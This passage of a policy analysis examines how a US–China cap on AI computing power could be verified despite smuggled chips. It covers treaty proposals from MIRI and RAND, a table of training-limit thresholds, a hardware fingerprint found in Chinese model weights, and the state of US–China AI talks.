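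The South African case suggests a way for Beijing to declare smuggled chips without formally admitting that they were smuggled. An agreement could require it to declare each chip's type and location but not how the chip reached China. Washington would still draw its own conclusions about the B200s, and the two governments could discuss the chips' history later or not at all.

The comparison with South Africa is less encouraging about checking. South Africa had made its own enriched uranium in a plant that kept records, whereas smuggled chips come from factories elsewhere and pass through companies that may no longer exist. South Africa had also given up its bombs and wanted to show that it had. A government that expected to go on using its smuggled chips might offer much less help. Most chips also lack anything like the americium in North Korea's waste, which was evidence of past activity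 whether or not North Korea wanted it known.

### What researchers say about undeclared chips

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements differ mainly in how small a group of hidden chips they need to find. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

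Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations, which helps explain why the threshold is so low. It would apply to most of the owners considered earlier. Even an owner with an average holding of 24 chips would have to register and probably move them.

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is their answer to the objection that old chips will soon matter little beside new ones. They also reject a purely voluntary declaration, because each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding something.

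Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared chips by comparing owners' reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies. They expect this to reveal even secret government projects, which will probably have bought chips "through traceable channels at some point". Smuggled chips are the hardest case for this method. In December 2025 The Information reported that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centers in countries that permitted their sale, waited for the suppliers' inspections, and then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Bloomberg's account of the report, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), says the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the chips. If the report is right, the sales records and even the inspection reports would show the chips in the wrong country.

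Nvidia knows how many chips it has made, so investigators could instead subtract the chips they locate outside China to estimate how many might be inside. But Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If investigators missed 3 percent of the chips elsewhere, their estimate would be off by as much as the entire smuggled stock.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the same weakness in export controls, which assume that somebody can detect diversion through third countries but provide no way to do so. A cap that relied on US export records to check China's declaration would also fail to detect diverted chips.

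Satellites may not find the data centers that hold uncounted chips. Scher and colleagues say that satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000 H100e by their electrical equipment and waste heat. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verifiers should track chips from the factory through each resale because they may not reliably detect secret data centers. It notes that about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would power about 8,000 accelerators, and nobody could tell from a building's power supply whether it held those or ordinary web servers.

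*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, allows for a much less complete register. It deals only with the use of thousands of chips for several months, so eight undeclared A100s at a university would not matter to the kind of agreement it considers. It treats checking what declared data centers are doing as a separate task from ruling out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips.

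Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and these still need substantial development. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which governments could start much sooner. The methods that rely on people look more promising for smuggled chips, because inspectors can't attach a monitoring device to a server they don't know about. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

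It also points out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would help if the baseline were incomplete. For example, Washington would only have to prove that Beijing had refused to let inspectors into a warehouse in Chengdu, not that the warehouse held 5,000 H100s. North Korea's declaration collapsed in much this way. An honest government that had overlooked the warehouse could let inspectors in and correct its declaration.

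For that to work, the agreement would have to allow corrections. Beijing could declare the chips it knew about and have two years, for example, to add others without penalty. Scher and colleagues' plan for reaching their treaty leaves room for such a period. Governments would start with limited declarations of chips, then exchange confidential annual reports on data centers' locations and capacities before negotiating binding limits. By then China would have been searching for several years, and both sides would have seen how much its figures changed.

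### How many hidden chips a training limit can tolerate

Limiting the size of training runs would reduce the problem, because a hidden chip would matter only if its owner could combine it with enough others. The table again assumes 90 days at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed.

| Largest permitted run, in operations | H100s needed to reach it | Share of the median smuggled stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.02% |
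| 10^25 | 1,600 | 0.25% |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 2.5% |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 25% |

If Beijing overlooked a tenth of the smuggled chips, or 66,000 H100e, a developer who controlled all of them still couldn't exceed a training limit of 10^27 operations within 90 days, because doing so would take more than seven months. With a limit of 10^24, the developer could use the same chips for about 400 forbidden runs at once. An incomplete register could therefore be good enough under the higher limit but nearly useless under the lower one.

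A high limit would become less restrictive over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number required falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^25 operations could produce a model as good as one that takes 10^27 today. If negotiators lowered the limit to keep up, smaller and smaller groups of hidden chips would be enough to exceed it, and officials would have to look for clusters they could previously ignore.

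One organization would also have to control those chips, because a thousand owners with 66 chips each couldn't easily train one model together. The danger comes from large private clusters, which are the easiest to find, and from a government that quietly gathers small ones. A Chinese government that wanted to obey a training limit could therefore probably do so with a rough register of chips, but Washington would still have to believe that it wanted to.

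### Whether the old chips will stop mattering

The problem could also shrink over time. If smuggling stopped at 660,000 H100e, smuggled chips would fall from about 35 percent of China's total to 22 percent once the recorded stock of 1.2 million doubled, and to 12 percent once it doubled again.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and about 1 million in each later year. At that rate, ignoring imports and worn-out chips, the recorded stock would double by about spring 2027 and double again in late 2029. Larger purchases of licensed Nvidia chips would bring both dates forward, but Beijing has been keeping most of those chips out.

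If smugglers kept bringing in 480,000 H100e a year, Epoch's median estimate for 2025, while Huawei added 880,000 a year, the smuggled share would stay at about 35 percent.

A cap on the total stock would also stop the dilution. Under a limit of 2 million H100e, China couldn't double its recorded stock even once. If it kept its 660,000 smuggled H100e and filled the rest of the allowance with legal and domestic chips, the smuggled share would settle at 33 percent and fall only as the smuggled chips broke down or their owners replaced them. Dilution therefore helps if a cap is several years away or applies only to new purchases, but it helps little under a limit on the whole stock that starts soon.

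Twelve percent of a stock of 5.5 million H100e is still 660,000 H100e, and the training limits in the table are the same however large the rest of China's stock is. Aging, however, would reduce the number of smuggled chips. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 390,000 H100e would remain after five years.

### The hardware fingerprint in model weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said the published files of Chinese AI models contained evidence of restricted chips. If his method works, outsiders could learn something about a developer's hardware without asking the developer or entering a data center. It would be the closest equivalent to the americium in North Korea's nuclear waste, from which inspectors inferred that the country had separated plutonium more times than it had declared.

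A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it processes information. Before training begins, software fills them with random-looking values generated from a single number called a seed. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers, and the arrangement of the values depends on how many workers there are. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40.

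Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving values. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, have 132 of the processing units that determine the layout. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* in Tom's Hardware.

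DePue found Blackwell layouts in six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The strongest result is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a real B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he selected, bit for bit. An H100 couldn't reproduce them, though it did reproduce the surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that he also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and that it gave the right answer every time.

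AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same layouts if someone switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. The exception would make little difference to American officials, since the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

The results show which kind of chip created the starting values, but a developer could have created them on one machine and trained the model on others. In a post that Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) quotes, DePue claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" and described a signature of the chip that trained the model. But according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, his report says that the fingerprint supports the inference that Blackwells did the training but doesn't prove it. The report also says that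 the findings don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. The developers could have rented them abroad, which was generally legal at the time.

Independent checking of DePue's results has been limited. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but he hasn't named the researchers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites an analysis by the outlet New Runtime, which found that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. These gaps make some of the six results harder to check than others, but they don't point to an error.

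The fingerprints add very little evidence about China's total. DePue estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, though he isn't confident in the number. If all were equivalent to B200s, they would come to about 27,000 H100e, or 4 percent of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. They could also all have been in Malaysia rather than China.

The method could be more informative about future models. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a big new model with a Blackwell fingerprint, and nobody has the American license now required to rent the developer that many chips. The US government will then have a good reason to ask where the chips are. Under a cap, the Chinese government's answer would have to be consistent with its declaration.

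But developers who know about the fingerprint can easily avoid leaving one by creating the starting values on an older chip, changing the software or keeping the weights private. North Korea, by contrast, couldn't alter the decay of its plutonium. The fingerprint may therefore be most useful for models released before DePue published his method, and least useful against a government or company trying to hide something.

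### The US–China dialogue on AI

The US and Chinese governments have begun talking regularly about AI, but no published account of the talks mentions limits on computing power. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Its stated purpose is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and the two sides also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China described much the same arrangement.

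CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said that he didn't want to open up American AI to China while the US was ahead. A mutual cap is therefore unlikely in the near future, since the US would have to accept a limit and let Chinese officials check its compliance.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda, saying he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI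 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum safety guardrails but doesn't specify them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says that at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

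Even the modest incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A chip declaration would need the same kind of reporting from many more owners, some of whom have good reason not to disclose their chips.

Beijing has also treated American proposals for limits with suspicion. At AI talks between the two countries in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to attendees quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser during the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American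 proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement didn't require either side to count anything.

If Washington proposed a compute cap, Beijing would probably ask it to relax export controls in exchange. That could make smuggled chips easier to discuss, because the two sides could settle the status of old chips and the terms for buying new ones in the same negotiation. The prospect of a trade could also give Beijing a reason to withhold its count until it knew what it would get for declaring the chips.
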